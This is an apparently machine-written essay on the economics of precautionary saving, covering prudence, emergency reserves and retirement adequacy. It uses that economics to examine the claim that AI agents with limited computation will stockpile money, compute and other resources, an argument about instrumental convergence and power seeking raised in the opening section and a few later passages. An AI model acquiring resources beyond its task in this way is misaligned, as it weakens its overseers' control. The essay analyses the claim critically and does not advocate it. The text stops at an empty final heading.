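# Why people save too little against risk, and what that implies for AI agents with limited computation

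## Why uncertainty gives an agent reason to save

Precautionary saving is the extra saving a decision-maker does because the future is uncertain. A bounded agent, one with limited computation, attention, memory or foresight, cannot work out in advance everything it will need, so it seems to need a larger reserve than an agent that can. One would therefore expect the precautionary motive to be strongest in agents with the least foresight. People are bounded agents, yet many have very little money they could spend in an emergency.

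An AI agent with limited computation cannot foresee everything its task will require, so it will have needs it did not plan for. Money, computing power and other general-purpose resources would cover many of those needs, which gives the agent reason to stockpile them. The tighter the limits on its computation, the stronger that reason. *Power seeking* illustrates this with two people taking a bus to the airport. If the bus breaks down, only the one with money for a taxi can change plans. The argument extends instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom (2012) set out that thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* with highly intelligent agents in mind.

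Human behaviour seems to contradict the idea that limits on thinking are enough to produce a strong drive to accumulate, since people have those limits and many lack the drive. Bostrom's account gives this objection some support, because he expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. A limited agent might therefore have an excellent reason to keep a reserve and never notice it. The strength of the objection depends on what makes an agent save, which economists can explain fairly exactly.

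### Risk aversion and prudence

Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of consumption. Marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of consumption, usually falls as consumption rises, so an extra 10 is worth more to someone living on 50 than to someone living on 150. This alone gives an agent reason to move resources from rich periods to poor ones. Discounting, which gives later utility less weight, works against saving. Borrowing limits stop people from spending future income early, but they also give people a reason to save beforehand, because a household that cannot borrow in a bad month has to absorb the whole loss at once.

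Diminishing marginal utility also makes an agent averse to risk, since losing 50 hurts more than gaining 50 helps. But risk aversion alone does not guarantee that an agent will save against risk. Heinzel and Peter, in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, trace the idea that uncertain income raises saving back to Keynes and Hicks, but the formal analysis came only in the late 1960s. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, used a two-period model to show that marginal utility must also be convex, meaning that it rises faster and faster as consumption falls.

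Kimball (1989) named this property prudence in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*. Prudence measures the propensity to "prepare and forearm oneself" against uncertainty, whereas risk aversion measures how much an agent dislikes uncertainty and would turn away from it. An agent can be risk-averse without being prudent. Suppose marginal utility falls in a straight line, from 0.75 at a consumption of 50 to 0.5 at 100 and 0.25 at 150. An even chance of 50 or 150 then gives an average marginal utility of 0.5, the same as a certain 100. The gamble therefore doesn't lead this agent to save more, even though the agent would pay to avoid it.

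### A worked example

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption, which is a curve rather than a straight line. Suppose an agent with this utility lives for two periods and has an income of 100 in the first, with no interest on savings and no discounting. If its income in the second period is certain to be 100 too, it spends 100 in each period and saves nothing.

Now let next period's income be 150 or 50 with equal chance, so that the average is still 100. If the agent saves nothing, one more unit of spending now is worth 1/100, or 0.01. A unit carried forward is worth 1/150 in the good case and 1/50 in the bad one, which averages 0.0133. Carrying some forward therefore pays, and it goes on paying until the two values meet. With s for the amount saved, that happens when

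1/(100 − s) = ½ × 1/(150 + s) + ½ × 1/(50 + s).

The right-hand side reduces to (100 + s) / ((150 + s)(50 + s)), and cross-multiplying gives s² + 100s − 1,250 = 0. The positive solution is about 11.2. The agent spends 88.8 now and either 161.2 or 61.2 later. Since it would have saved nothing under certainty, all of the 11.2 is precautionary saving.

Kimball also found that an agent facing a small risk saves as if its future resources were lower by roughly its prudence times half the variance of the risk. Here prudence is 2/100 and half the variance is 1,250, so the reduction is 25. With no savings yet, the agent treats the gamble like a sure income of 75 (1/75 is indeed 0.0133). Facing a sure 75, it would save 12.5. Facing the gamble, it saves a little less, because each unit saved makes the bad outcome less severe and so weakens the motive to save more.

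Stronger aversion to risk usually brings stronger prudence. Carroll and Kimball (2006), in *Precautionary Saving and Precautionary Wealth*, note that in the standard family of utility functions relative prudence equals relative risk aversion plus one, so it is 2 for logarithmic utility, where relative risk aversion is 1. They also report two very different estimates of risk aversion. One team asked respondents to the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey, about hypothetical gambles over lifetime income and estimated a median of 6.3. Another team fitted a model to how consumption changes with age and estimated about 1.4. In the example, a risk aversion of 1.4 gives saving of about 12.8 and a risk aversion of 6.3 gives about 20.9. The fitted model may have assumed too much income risk, which would explain part of the gap, but Carroll and Kimball left the discrepancy unresolved. If the survey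 answers are right, people have reason to hold more savings than they do.

The argument so far concerns risk to income. Sandmo (1970), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions*, separated this from risk to the savings themselves. When only income is uncertain, savings are the part of its future resources that an agent can count on. When the savings are at risk, an agent that saves more also stands to lose more. Sandmo cites the economist Alfred Marshall, who blamed the thriftlessness of early times on people seeing peasants lose their small stores to someone stronger. With logarithmic utility and no other income, an agent with 100 saves 50 whatever the return, because doubling the return doubles what each saved unit becomes but halves what each resulting unit is worth to the agent. Janiak and Rojas King (2024), in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?*, likewise found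 that prudence does not guarantee extra saving when prices are uncertain. So an agent whose stockpile might expire, lose value or be taken has no general reason to enlarge it when uncertainty increases.

An AI agent need not have a curved utility function, since its designers may have set it to maximise a sum of rewards. It can still have reason to avoid running out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analysed risk-neutral agents whose task may end when their resources are gone. When resources were low, these agents acted conservatively over long horizons and took risks over short ones. The threat of termination therefore partly substitutes for prudence, but only when the agent has enough future left to protect.

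Carroll (1992) showed that, over many periods, consumers who are both impatient and prudent can have a target stock of wealth. They save when their wealth is below the target and spend the surplus when it is above. In *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, Carroll and Shanker (2025) worked out how impatient consumers must be for a finite target to exist.

### How much an agent saves, and how much more it saves when risk rises

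A variant of the example shows why a small reserve is weak evidence of a weak motive to save against risk. Suppose the agent can borrow and has a discount factor of 0.75, so that utility next period counts three quarters as much as utility now. If next period's income is certain to be 100, the agent borrows 14.3. If the income is either 150 or 50, it neither borrows nor saves. Risk therefore raises its saving by 14.3, more than it raised the patient agent's, but an observer who looked only at its savings in the risky case might conclude that risk had no effect.

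| Agent | Saving if next income is surely 100 | Saving if next income is 150 or 50 | Response to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Impatient (discount factor 0.75) | −14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| Patient, but overlooks the risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts aside 10 out of habit | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The impatient agent and the one that overlooks the risk end up with the same savings for opposite reasons. Whether they save too little depends on the benchmark. If each is judged by its own preferences, the impatient agent saves enough, while the agent that overlooks the risk saves 11.2 too little. The habitual saver has considerable savings but would not add to them if its job became less secure. If a borrowing limit prevented the impatient agent from borrowing, it would save 0 under certainty too, and its response to risk would not appear in the data even though its preferences had not changed.

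Carroll and Kimball draw a related distinction between precautionary saving, a flow, and precautionary wealth, the stock that past saving has built up. In *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, Kennickell and Lusardi used American households' answers to a survey question about how much precautionary wealth they wanted. They found a precautionary motive in virtually every type of household, but it did not account for large amounts of wealth among the young and middle-aged.

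The prediction about AI is partly that an agent will seek more resources as its needs become harder to foresee. The usual objection from human behaviour is that many people have little saved. That low level of savings would count against this part of the prediction only if people also failed to save more when their risks grew.

### Which limits on thinking?

Limited computation gives an agent one direct reason to accumulate results and tools. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the theory of an ideal agent with unlimited computation leaves out the benefit of doing a calculation once and reusing the result. For an agent that can do only a fixed amount of work, a stored result or a finished tool can be worth having because it helps with later decisions.

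Extra resources in general are harder to justify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that new options cannot lower the best expected value an agent could attain if they take nothing to acquire and leave the old options as good as before. But acquisition takes time and can provoke others, and in the worked example every unit held in reserve is a unit not consumed. The result also describes what a perfect planner could attain, and an agent with limited computation may not find the best use of what it has stored.

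Herbert Simon called decision-making under such constraints "bounded rationality". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the term for limits of information, computation and time in both human and artificial agents. The term now covers several different failings, which do not all affect saving in the same direction.

Some people have present bias, which means they give the present more weight than they would accept when planning ahead. This lowers saving, but it probably isn't a shortage of thinking, because an agent with unlimited computation could have the same preferences. If present bias explained most of the shortfall in human savings, we could learn little from that shortfall about the effects of limited computation.

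The prediction about AI is closer to a case of noisy foresight, where the effect on saving depends on whether the agent allows for the noise. Suppose next period's income will really be 150 or 50. An agent that knows its forecasts are poor might widen the range to 160 or 40, and it would then save 15.6. An overconfident agent that expects 120 or 80 saves only 2.0. Both forecast badly, but the argument that unforeseen needs lead to stockpiling holds only for the first, because an agent has no motive to prepare for a need it does not suspect.

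An inattentive agent may have all the information it needs and a sound way of using it, but keep saving as if its circumstances hadn't changed. This mainly impairs how its saving responds to risk. The level of saving could be too high or too low, depending on when the agent last checked its circumstances. An agent that pays full attention can still lack knowledge. It may see the risk clearly but misjudge what saving would achieve, for instance by underestimating how interest builds up over thirty years. The two-period example has no interest, so that error can't arise there.

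Slow learning prolongs any of these mistakes. In the example the bad outcome occurs half the time, so an agent that faced the situation repeatedly would soon learn the consequences of an empty reserve. It would learn far more slowly if losses were rare. If a disaster has a one-in-fifty chance of striking in any year, an agent that learns only from its own experience has about a two-thirds chance of going twenty years without seeing one, and so without any evidence that its reserve is too small.

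## How much people set aside for emergencies, and how they respond to risk

In October 2025 the US Federal Reserve (2026) asked American adults how they would pay an unexpected 400-dollar bill. Some 63 percent said they would use cash, savings or a credit card that they would pay off at the next statement, the same share as a year earlier. *Savings and Investments*, a section of the survey report, reports that 15 percent would pay the bill off gradually on a card, 10 percent would borrow from friends or family, and 12 percent could not pay it at all.

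When people were asked how large an emergency expense they could cover from savings alone, rather than how they would pay for one, 70 percent said 500 dollars or more. So some people have the money but would rather borrow, perhaps to keep their cash for something worse. Eighteen percent could not have covered even 100 dollars from savings.

Getting through a job loss takes a larger reserve. In the same survey, 55 percent of adults said they had set aside enough for three months of expenses, down from 59 percent in 2021. Another 15 percent could have managed by borrowing, selling assets or drawing on other savings, and 30 percent could not have managed. These answers are rough, since only half of adults said they could meet a 2,000-dollar expense from savings "right now", even though many families spend more than that in three months. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people count retirement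 funds toward the three months but would use them only after a long time without work. EBRI's *Emergency Savings* (2019), from a US institute that studies employee benefits, added up the savings that workers' families reported and found them even less prepared.

Three months of expenses is a rule of thumb for emergency savings. Chang, Hanna and Fan (1997) built a three-period model in which many consumers who hold less than that may be acting rationally. In US survey data from 1983 to 1986, they found that households with reason to expect their real income to fall were more likely to hold an adequate reserve.

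### What households say they need

Another benchmark is the household's own target, which Kennickell and Lusardi took from surveys in 1995 and 1998. Among working households that didn't own a business, the median target was 5,000 dollars in 1995 prices. As a share of a year's normal income, the median was about 10 percent, or roughly five weeks' worth, so a typical household wanted much less than the three-month rule requires.

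In 48 percent of these households, financial assets such as bank deposits, shares and bonds were worth less than the stated target. The share fell to 17 percent when Kennickell and Lusardi also counted half the value of home equity and vehicles, 30 percent of retirement accounts and some other assets, after subtracting near-term debt payments. Many of the households that looked short of money therefore had wealth in forms that are slow or costly to spend.

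Together, all the targets, including those of older people and business owners, equal 8 percent of total household wealth and nearly 20 percent of financial assets. Working households had higher targets if they lived in states with more unemployment or did not have a good idea of next year's income. Health risk and uncertainty about length of life also raised targets.

### Wealth and income risk

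In *How Important Is Precautionary Saving?*, Carroll and Samwick (1998) tested whether people with riskier incomes actually hold more wealth. Using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same American families for many years, they related each household's wealth to the uncertainty of its income. They then simulated how much wealth there would be if everyone faced only as much uncertainty as the safest group, and attributed between 32 and 50 percent of the wealth in their sample to the extra uncertainty.

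Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, repeated the exercise with households whose heads were aged 26 to 50. They used seven years of income to estimate how much each household's income varied, separating lasting changes from temporary ones. Because the figures for a single household contain a lot of error, they predicted its risk from characteristics such as occupation and industry. They then compared the wealth of households with similar long-run incomes but different risks. Removing all income risk would have reduced wealth by almost half, close to the earlier result.

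That result depended on business owners, who had nearly three times as much wealth as other households and nearly twice as much income risk. They also had reasons besides risk to build up wealth. Only about 30 percent had a private pension, compared with 54 percent of other people, and many wanted to pass the business on. When Hurst and colleagues left them out, the precautionary share fell to about zero, though the margin of error allowed for as much as 12 percent. When they instead left out the fifth of households with the highest incomes, the share was still 40 percent, so including rich people does not by itself explain the result.

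Carroll and Samwick had also found that their estimate fell when they left out farmers and the self-employed. Hurst and colleagues report that it fell to essentially zero, while Kennickell and Lusardi describe a drop of 50 to 60 percent in the measured effect of risk, which left it statistically insignificant. Carroll and Samwick preferred to keep these groups because their incomes supply much of the variation in risk that the method needs. That would be a good reason if business owners differed from employees only in the risk they face, which is hard to believe given the gap in pensions alone. The estimate of about half is probably far too high for ordinary employees.

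### Cautious people in safe jobs

Job choice also creates a bias in the other direction. People who dislike risk may choose secure jobs and save more than others would in the same job. Comparing savings in safe and risky occupations then makes the response to risk look too small.

The two-period example from the previous section shows how large the error can be. Suppose a safer job pays 130 or 70 next period and a riskier one pays 150 or 50, with equal chances in each case. The cautious worker has a relative risk aversion of 6.3 and the bold worker 1.4, the two estimates Carroll and Kimball reported.

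| Worker | Saves in the safer job | Saves in the riskier job | Response to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10.5 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| Bold | 5.1 | 12.8 | 7.7 |

If the cautious worker takes the safer job and saves 10.5, and the bold one takes the riskier job and saves 12.8, an economist comparing them sees a difference of only 2.3. The extra risk therefore seems to have little effect on saving, although it would raise either worker's saving by at least three times that difference.

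German reunification offered a way around this problem. In *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) compared civil servants, whose jobs are very secure, with other workers. West Germans had chosen their jobs knowing how secure each one was. East Germans had chosen theirs under a different system, and reunification in 1990 changed the risks of those jobs, so their caution should have been much less related to the job risk they now faced. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found that cautious people do choose low-risk occupations, and that this considerably reduces total precautionary wealth, since a secure job reduces the need for a reserve.

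In *Precautionary saving and income uncertainty in Germany*, Bartzsch (2006) dealt with the same bias by including a survey measure of each person's risk aversion. He related German households' wealth in 2002 to the uncertainty of their incomes over the previous years, and estimated that about 20 percent of net financial wealth was precautionary. He excluded the self-employed, so business owners can't explain the result. The estimate is close to the figure for American households, whose stated targets add up to 20 percent of their financial assets, though the two methods have little in common. Housing wealth did not appear to serve as a buffer.

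German saving rates after reunification also fit a precautionary motive. *The Response of Household Saving to the Large Shock of German Reunification* documents that East Germans saved a larger share of their income than West Germans. The gap was wider for older generations and narrowed over time in every generation. A life-cycle model, in which households plan their saving over their whole lives, could reproduce this pattern only with a precautionary motive. The narrowing is consistent with East Germans saving toward a target stock of wealth. Bartzsch notes that households that have reached their target need not have an unusual saving rate.

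China had a comparable shock in the late 1990s, when reforms led state-owned enterprises to lay off large numbers of workers. Liu (2014), in *Job Uncertainty and Chinese Household Savings*, reports an estimate that precautionary saving driven by the reforms explains about a third of the wealth urban households accumulated between 1995 and 2002. This share is much larger than the one the American comparison found among employees. People may respond more strongly to a sudden change they can see around them than to a lasting difference between occupations, though the countries also differ in how much help the unemployed receive.

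### Unexpected expenses

Most of these studies concern income, but an emergency can also be a broken car or a medical bill. *The surprisingly low importance of income uncertainty for precaution* (Fulford, 2015) uses the same US survey question about emergency savings as Kennickell and Lusardi. People who felt less certain about their income did not hold more liquid savings or want a larger reserve. Working in an occupation with more volatile income made no difference either. Households rarely gave unemployment as a reason to save, and seemed much more concerned about unexpected spending.

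This conflicts only partly with Kennickell and Lusardi's finding that stated targets rise with income risk. They too found that unemployment risk accounted for little of the total, and that health risk led to the largest reserves.

Fulford and Low (2026), in *Expense shocks matter*, used US surveys from 2022 to 2025 to measure how often households face unexpected expenses. In a given year, 68 percent of households had a significant unexpected expense they could put a figure on, and 30 percent had a significant drop in income. Unexpected expenses cost the average household 10.3 percent of its income, while income drops cost it 5.6 percent. Expenses that used up at least 80 percent of a year's income were five times as common as income drops of that size. Jobs were plentiful in those years, which may have made income drops unusually rare, but expenses were still larger when compared with income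 drops in data covering several business cycles.

Fulford and Low then put both income and expense shocks into a model of saving. About 70 percent of precautionary wealth in the model was due to expense shocks, partly because savings are better suited to a temporary setback than to a lasting loss of income. If this is right, studies of income risk miss most of what people save against. The argument about AI agents also concerns unforeseen needs, which are more like unexpected expenses than variable income.

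However, the model makes low wealth harder to explain. Its households know how likely the expenses are and plan for them, so they end up with as little wealth as real households only if they are impatient. The model doesn't show whether real people are that impatient or underestimate how often cars break down.

### Reasons for a small reserve

Credit cards make it easy to borrow in an emergency, but the interest can be expensive. Relatives may lend on better terms. Kennickell and Lusardi found that working households wanted larger reserves when they were more likely to have trouble borrowing, which is what we would expect if credit takes the place of savings.

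Public benefits can reduce saving by making bad outcomes less severe. If they are means-tested, they can also discourage saving because a household with savings may lose its entitlement. Kennickell and Lusardi credit Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes (1995) with showing how strongly this discourages low-income households from holding wealth, even when they face high risk. In the United States, for example, Supplemental Security Income limits the resources a recipient may own.

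The worked example separates the two effects. The patient agent with logarithmic utility, whose next income is 150 or 50, saves 11.2 without any benefit. If it will receive 10 in the bad case regardless of its savings, it saves 6.6. If the benefit instead tops its resources up to 60, the agent saves nothing, even though its prudence and the risk to its earnings are unchanged. In the bad case, each of the first 10 units it saved would reduce the benefit by one unit, so those savings would add nothing to its resources.

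Low income only partly explains why people lack emergency savings. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 21 percent of adults with family incomes below $25,000 had three months of expenses set aside, compared with 75 percent of those above $100,000. Some poor households have nothing left to save. But three months of expenses is a smaller sum for a family that spends less, and such a family often needs a reserve more. JPMorganChase points out that a household with plenty of spare income each month can pay for an emergency out of that income, while one that spends nearly everything on essentials cannot. Some households may also lack savings because they just spent them on an emergency, since those most exposed to shocks are most likely to have had one recently.

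Credit, family help and benefits can justify a reserve well below three months of expenses. They explain less well why nearly half of working households had less in financial assets than they said they needed, because people could take this help into account when they named the amount. Recent bad luck or wealth held in other forms could explain much of that shortfall, and some respondents may have named an amount they could never afford to save.

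People's responses to risk support the precautionary motive more strongly than their low savings suggest. People saved more after large, visible increases in risk, but ordinary differences in income risk between American employees had little measurable effect on saving. None of these studies compared people with better and worse foresight, so they do not show whether someone who foresees less will save more.

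## Whether American households save too little for retirement

Retirement is one of the largest expenses people save for, and they can foresee it decades ahead, unlike a broken car. Economists still disagree about whether Americans save enough for it. *Will the real retirement crisis please stand up?* compares two estimates from the 2000s: 4 percent of households had less wealth than they needed according to a life-cycle model, while 44 percent were at risk according to an index based on replacing income. Most of the gap comes from a few assumptions about how people want their spending to change as they age.

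### A wealth target for each household

In *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?*, Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006) studied 6,322 households from the 1992 Health and Retirement Study, which interviewed people aged 51 to 61 and their spouses. Using up to 41 years of Social Security earnings records, they calculated how much wealth each household should have built up by 1992.

They first estimated what each household could have expected to earn at every age, and how much its actual earnings might differ. They assumed that all households had the same preferences, with a relative risk aversion of 3 and an annual discount factor of 0.96, and that savings earned a risk-free 4 percent after inflation.

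Next they worked backwards from age 100, the last year of life in the model, when a household has no reason to keep anything and so spends all it has. From that they worked out how much to keep at 99, for any level of wealth and medical costs, then at 98, and so on back to the first year of work. The resulting rules give the amount to save at each age in any circumstances, allowing for uncertain earnings, medical bills in retirement, an unknown length of life, taxes, pensions and public benefits.

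Finally, they started each household with no wealth and applied the rules to its actual earnings, one year at a time. The household's target is the wealth it would have reached by 1992. Two households with the same lifetime earnings can have quite different targets, depending on when they earned more and when they earned less.

Only 15.6 percent of households had less than their target, and half of those were short by less than about $5,300. The median target was about $63,000, while median wealth was about $103,000. Households with low lifetime earnings fell short more often, but earnings made no significant difference once Scholz and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. Single people were much more likely to fall short than couples, and they tended to have earned less.

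The targets accounted for 86 percent of the variation in households' wealth. A rule of saving a constant share of income accounted for less than 16 percent, even with the best-fitting share. However, some of the model's success comes from giving each household its own expected level of earnings, estimated from its own record. When similar households shared one expected level, the targets accounted for 45 percent. A close fit is also weak evidence that people save enough, because the targets would account for all the variation in wealth even if every household had exactly half its target.

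*Are All Americans Saving Optimally for Retirement?* (Scholz and Seshadri, 2008) extended the analysis to 2004 and found only 3.6 percent of households below their targets. The share was 10.2 percent in the youngest group, born between 1948 and 1953.

### A target for replacing income

The National Retirement Risk Index, published by the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, estimates how many working-age households will be unable to maintain their standard of living in retirement. The center's researchers project each household's replacement rate, which is its retirement income divided by its average income before retirement, and compare it with the rate the household would need to keep its consumption steady. A household is counted as at risk if its projected rate is more than 10 percent below the rate it needs. For example, a household that needs 75 percent of its earlier income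 is at risk if its projected rate is below 67.5 percent.

Yin, Chen and Munnell (2024) estimated in the latest release of *The National Retirement Risk Index* that 39 percent of households were at risk in 2022, down from 47 percent in 2019. Rising house prices accounted for 5.1 percentage points of that fall. Among renters, 72 percent were at risk, compared with 24 percent of homeowners. The index uses a survey that the Federal Reserve runs every three years. The 2025 survey, described in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), came too late for this release.

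House prices matter so much because the index assumes that homeowners take out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the house that falls due only when the owner dies, moves out or sells. It also assumes that households buy an annuity with their savings, which pays an income for life. Few people do either. Brookings' *Strategies to restore lifetime income to retirement plans* describes annuities as still rare in 2026, despite demand from retirees. The index may therefore understate the problem, as the Center for Retirement Research's *Yes, There Is a Retirement Crisis* argues in reply to critics who consider the index too pessimistic.

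### Why the two measures disagree

In *Are Retirees Falling Short?*, Munnell, Rutledge and Webb (2014) compared the two methods on people of the same age in the same year. For those aged 51 to 61 in 1992, the index put 19 percent at risk, close to the life-cycle model's 16 percent. By 2004 the index had risen sharply for people in their fifties, as Social Security replaced less of their income, interest rates fell, and employers moved from traditional pensions to individual retirement accounts. The life-cycle model still showed few households saving too little.

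To explain the remaining gap, Munnell and colleagues put two of the life-cycle model's assumptions into the index.

| Method | Share of people in their fifties falling short, 2004 |
|---|---|
| Index as usually calculated | 35% |
| Index, if spending declines during retirement | 24% |
| Index, if spending also falls when children leave home | 11.5% |
| Life-cycle model | 8% |

Spending declines in the life-cycle model because people may not live to spend what they save. A unit saved becomes 1.04 units next year, which the household multiplies by 0.96 for discounting and by its chance of being alive. If survival is certain, the product is 0.998, so spending stays almost level. If a single person has a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, the product is 0.899. Leaving aside medical costs and other risks, a person with a relative risk aversion of 3 should then spend 96.5 percent as much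 next year as this year, since the cube root of 0.899 is 0.965.

Retirees who accept this decline can spend more at the start. Munnell and colleagues calculated that a typical couple would spend 7.9 percent of its wealth in the first year, whereas an annuity that kept up with inflation would pay 5.15 percent. The couple therefore needs about two thirds as much wealth for a given standard of living in the first year of retirement.

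The assumption that parents spend less once their children leave home has a similar effect. The life-cycle model adjusts spending for household size by counting each child as 0.7 of an adult and raising the total to the power of 0.7. This gives 2.36 for a couple with two children and 1.62 for the couple alone. A family that spends 60,000 dollars a year with both children at home should therefore spend about 41,400 after they leave. The parents can then save more, and they need less for retirement because they have a lower level of spending to maintain. If they spend the difference on themselves instead, they save less and need a larger retirement fund to keep up that spending.

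It is unclear whether parents spend less after their children leave home. Munnell and colleagues cite one study in which household spending did not fall, but they note that its sample was small and consider the question unresolved. The Center for Retirement Research later argued that the evidence does not support such a fall. Scholz and Seshadri object that replacement rates ignore the role of children.

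Housing matters to both methods. Scholz and colleagues count all of a household's home equity toward its target. When they counted only half, the share of households falling short rose from 16 to 39 percent, although many of these were still close to their targets. Munnell and colleagues point out that people seldom keep moving to smaller homes as they age, so those who stay put would have to cut their other spending more.

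A lower assumed return has opposite effects in the two methods. In the index, the long decline in interest rates put more households at risk, because a given sum bought less retirement income. In the life-cycle model, a lower return reduces the target, because saving is less rewarding and past savings would have grown more slowly. Munnell and colleagues object to the 4 percent return for a different reason, that nobody has been able to earn it safely since about 2000. In the simple case from the first section, risky returns would leave saving unchanged with logarithmic utility. With the life-cycle model's higher risk aversion, risky returns would increase saving, so the model's targets are probably too low for more recent savers.

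Munnell and colleagues report that the ratio of household wealth to income at each age stayed almost the same from 1983 to 2010, although longer lives, higher medical costs and the shift away from traditional pensions all gave people reason to hold more wealth. Either earlier households had more than they needed, or later ones failed to adjust. The second explanation would fit inattentive savers, who keep to old habits when circumstances change, but we can't tell from the ratio alone which is right.

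### Preferences the model assumes

Almost any amount of saving can look optimal in a life-cycle model if the discount factor is low enough. Someone who overspends through weakness of will might then be classed as simply caring less about the future. Scholz and colleagues did not measure how patient their households were, so their conclusion would mean little if it depended heavily on the discount factor they chose.

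They tested this by recalculating every household's target under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Share of households below target |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Discount factor of 0.93 | 11.9% |
| No discounting | 21.1% |
| Relative risk aversion of 5 | 31.6% |
| Return of 7 percent | 35.9% |
| Longer-lasting changes in earnings | 25.8% |

Even with no discounting, about four fifths of households met their targets. This is good evidence against the objection that the model makes saving look adequate by assuming impatience, at least for these households. The results are less reassuring if households are very risk averse. Carroll and Kimball reported a survey estimate of risk aversion of 6.3, higher than any value in the table, from respondents to the same Health and Retirement Study. If those answers are accurate, more than a third of these households may have had too little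 saved.

Scholz and colleagues also stress that they did not adjust the model to fit the data. They admit that people could be planning badly and errors in the model could be hiding it, but they think this coincidence is unlikely. A harder problem is that many households had far more than their targets. These households may have wanted to leave an inheritance or expected cuts to Social Security, but they may also have made mistakes, so Scholz and colleagues say they cannot settle whether Americans save optimally.

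### Spending after retirement

Another way to judge whether people save enough is to look at how their spending changes when they retire. Someone who has planned for retirement should not have to cut consumption suddenly, yet many studies found that spending fell. Aguiar and Hurst (2005), in *Consumption versus Expenditure*, suggested that poor planning need not be the cause, because retired people have more time to look for bargains and cook at home, and so can eat as well for less money. Using detailed food diaries from American households, they found that neither the quality nor the quantity of food declined with retirement. Unemployed people did eat less well, which suggests that the diaries could detect real hardship.

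Hurst later reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that the average decline in spending at retirement was limited to food and work-related costs such as transport and clothing. Some households made much larger cuts, but often because bad health had forced them to retire.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation based on free time. Stephens and Toohey consistently found that people eat less after retiring. Flamang estimated that lower prices for identical products account for at most 8.5 percent of the fall in spending, and found that people bought fewer goods, and of lower quality. They also spent less on ingredients and supplies for work at home. *Households’ joint consumption spending and home production responses to retirement* reports that work at home makes up for part of the lost spending, but that the categories it can easily replace were only about 12 percent of spending before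 retirement.

The decline may also take time to appear. Munnell and colleagues followed people for several years after they retired and found that median spending was 23 percent lower than when they were working. Spending by people who kept working hardly changed. The life-cycle model predicts a fall of about 8 percent over ten years, so Munnell and colleagues concluded that retirees had probably been surprised by how little they could afford. Bad health could also explain part of the difference, if it led people both to retire and to spend less. Free time is unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from poor planning.

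### What people wish they had done

Researchers can also ask older people to judge their own saving. Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (*Saving Regret*, 2018) asked Americans aged 60 to 79 whether they would have saved differently if they could live their lives again. Between 61 and 67 percent said they should have saved more, depending on the wording. Because it is easy to wish for more savings, the researchers then asked what respondents would have spent less on, and let those who had no answer change their minds. The share then fell to 59 percent.

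Undersaving is very common by this benchmark, but people can regret how much they saved without having made a mistake. In the worked example from the first section, the patient agent saves 11.2 because its next income will be either 150 or 50. If that income is 50, the agent will wish it had saved 25, so it could have spent 75 in each period. In a survey of many such agents, half would say they wish they had saved more, even though all of them saved the right amount.

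Bad luck seems to explain much of the regret. Among people who regretted their saving, 66 percent had suffered an economically damaging event such as unemployment or illness, compared with 43 percent of the others. Those with regrets were also more likely to say that their Social Security benefits had been lower than expected. *Saving regret and procrastination* (Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, found that people with traits associated with procrastination expressed regret about as often as people without them.

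*Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore* (Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan, 2026) found that about half of people aged 60 to 74 in the two countries regretted not having saved more. In both countries, regret was again more closely related to economic shocks than to procrastination. It was more common in the United States, where people had suffered more shocks. Singapore requires people to save for retirement, housing and health costs, and this appears to soften the lasting effects of shocks.

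These surveys weaken the case that procrastination is the main cause of undersaving. They don't show whether people underestimated the chance of losing a job or falling ill, which would be a failure of foresight, or judged it correctly and were unlucky.

### Wealth in old age

Some older people seem to have saved more than they needed. Börsch-Supan and colleagues cite an estimate that 75 percent of American retirees have enough to last the rest of their lives. They also cite research suggesting that older generations in Germany, Italy and Japan saved too much, given their generous public pensions. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group in the United States.

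Even if retirees steadily spent their savings, the oldest families might not have less wealth than younger ones, because the comparison is between different generations and wealthy people tend to live longer. Asset prices also matter. CBS News reports in *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* that this group's net worth rose 37 percent in three years, far more than cautious spending could produce.

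Retirees who spend slowly may have good reasons. They don't know how long they will live or whether they will need expensive care, and few have an annuity to keep them from outliving their money. Part of what looks like excess retirement saving may therefore be precautionary. Other retirees plan to leave money to their children. Scholz and colleagues found that households expecting to leave a large inheritance were more likely to have exceeded their targets.

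### Retirement wealth and emergency reserves

A household can be on course for retirement and still have no money for an emergency, because much of its wealth may be in its home or a retirement account. Scholz and colleagues calculated a median wealth target of only $2,050, including housing, for the lowest tenth of lifetime earners. The target is low because Social Security replaces a larger share of low earnings, and means-tested benefits reduce the reward for saving more.

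Their model also leaves out medical bills before retirement, as well as car repairs and similar surprises at any age. A household that meets its retirement target may therefore have no reserve against the unexpected expenses that account for most precautionary wealth in Fulford and Low's model.

Households may also need little foresight to save for retirement. Social Security contributions are compulsory, many employers enrol workers in retirement plans automatically, and each mortgage payment adds to home equity. People can therefore reach retirement with enough wealth without working out how much they would need.

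## How present bias lowers saving

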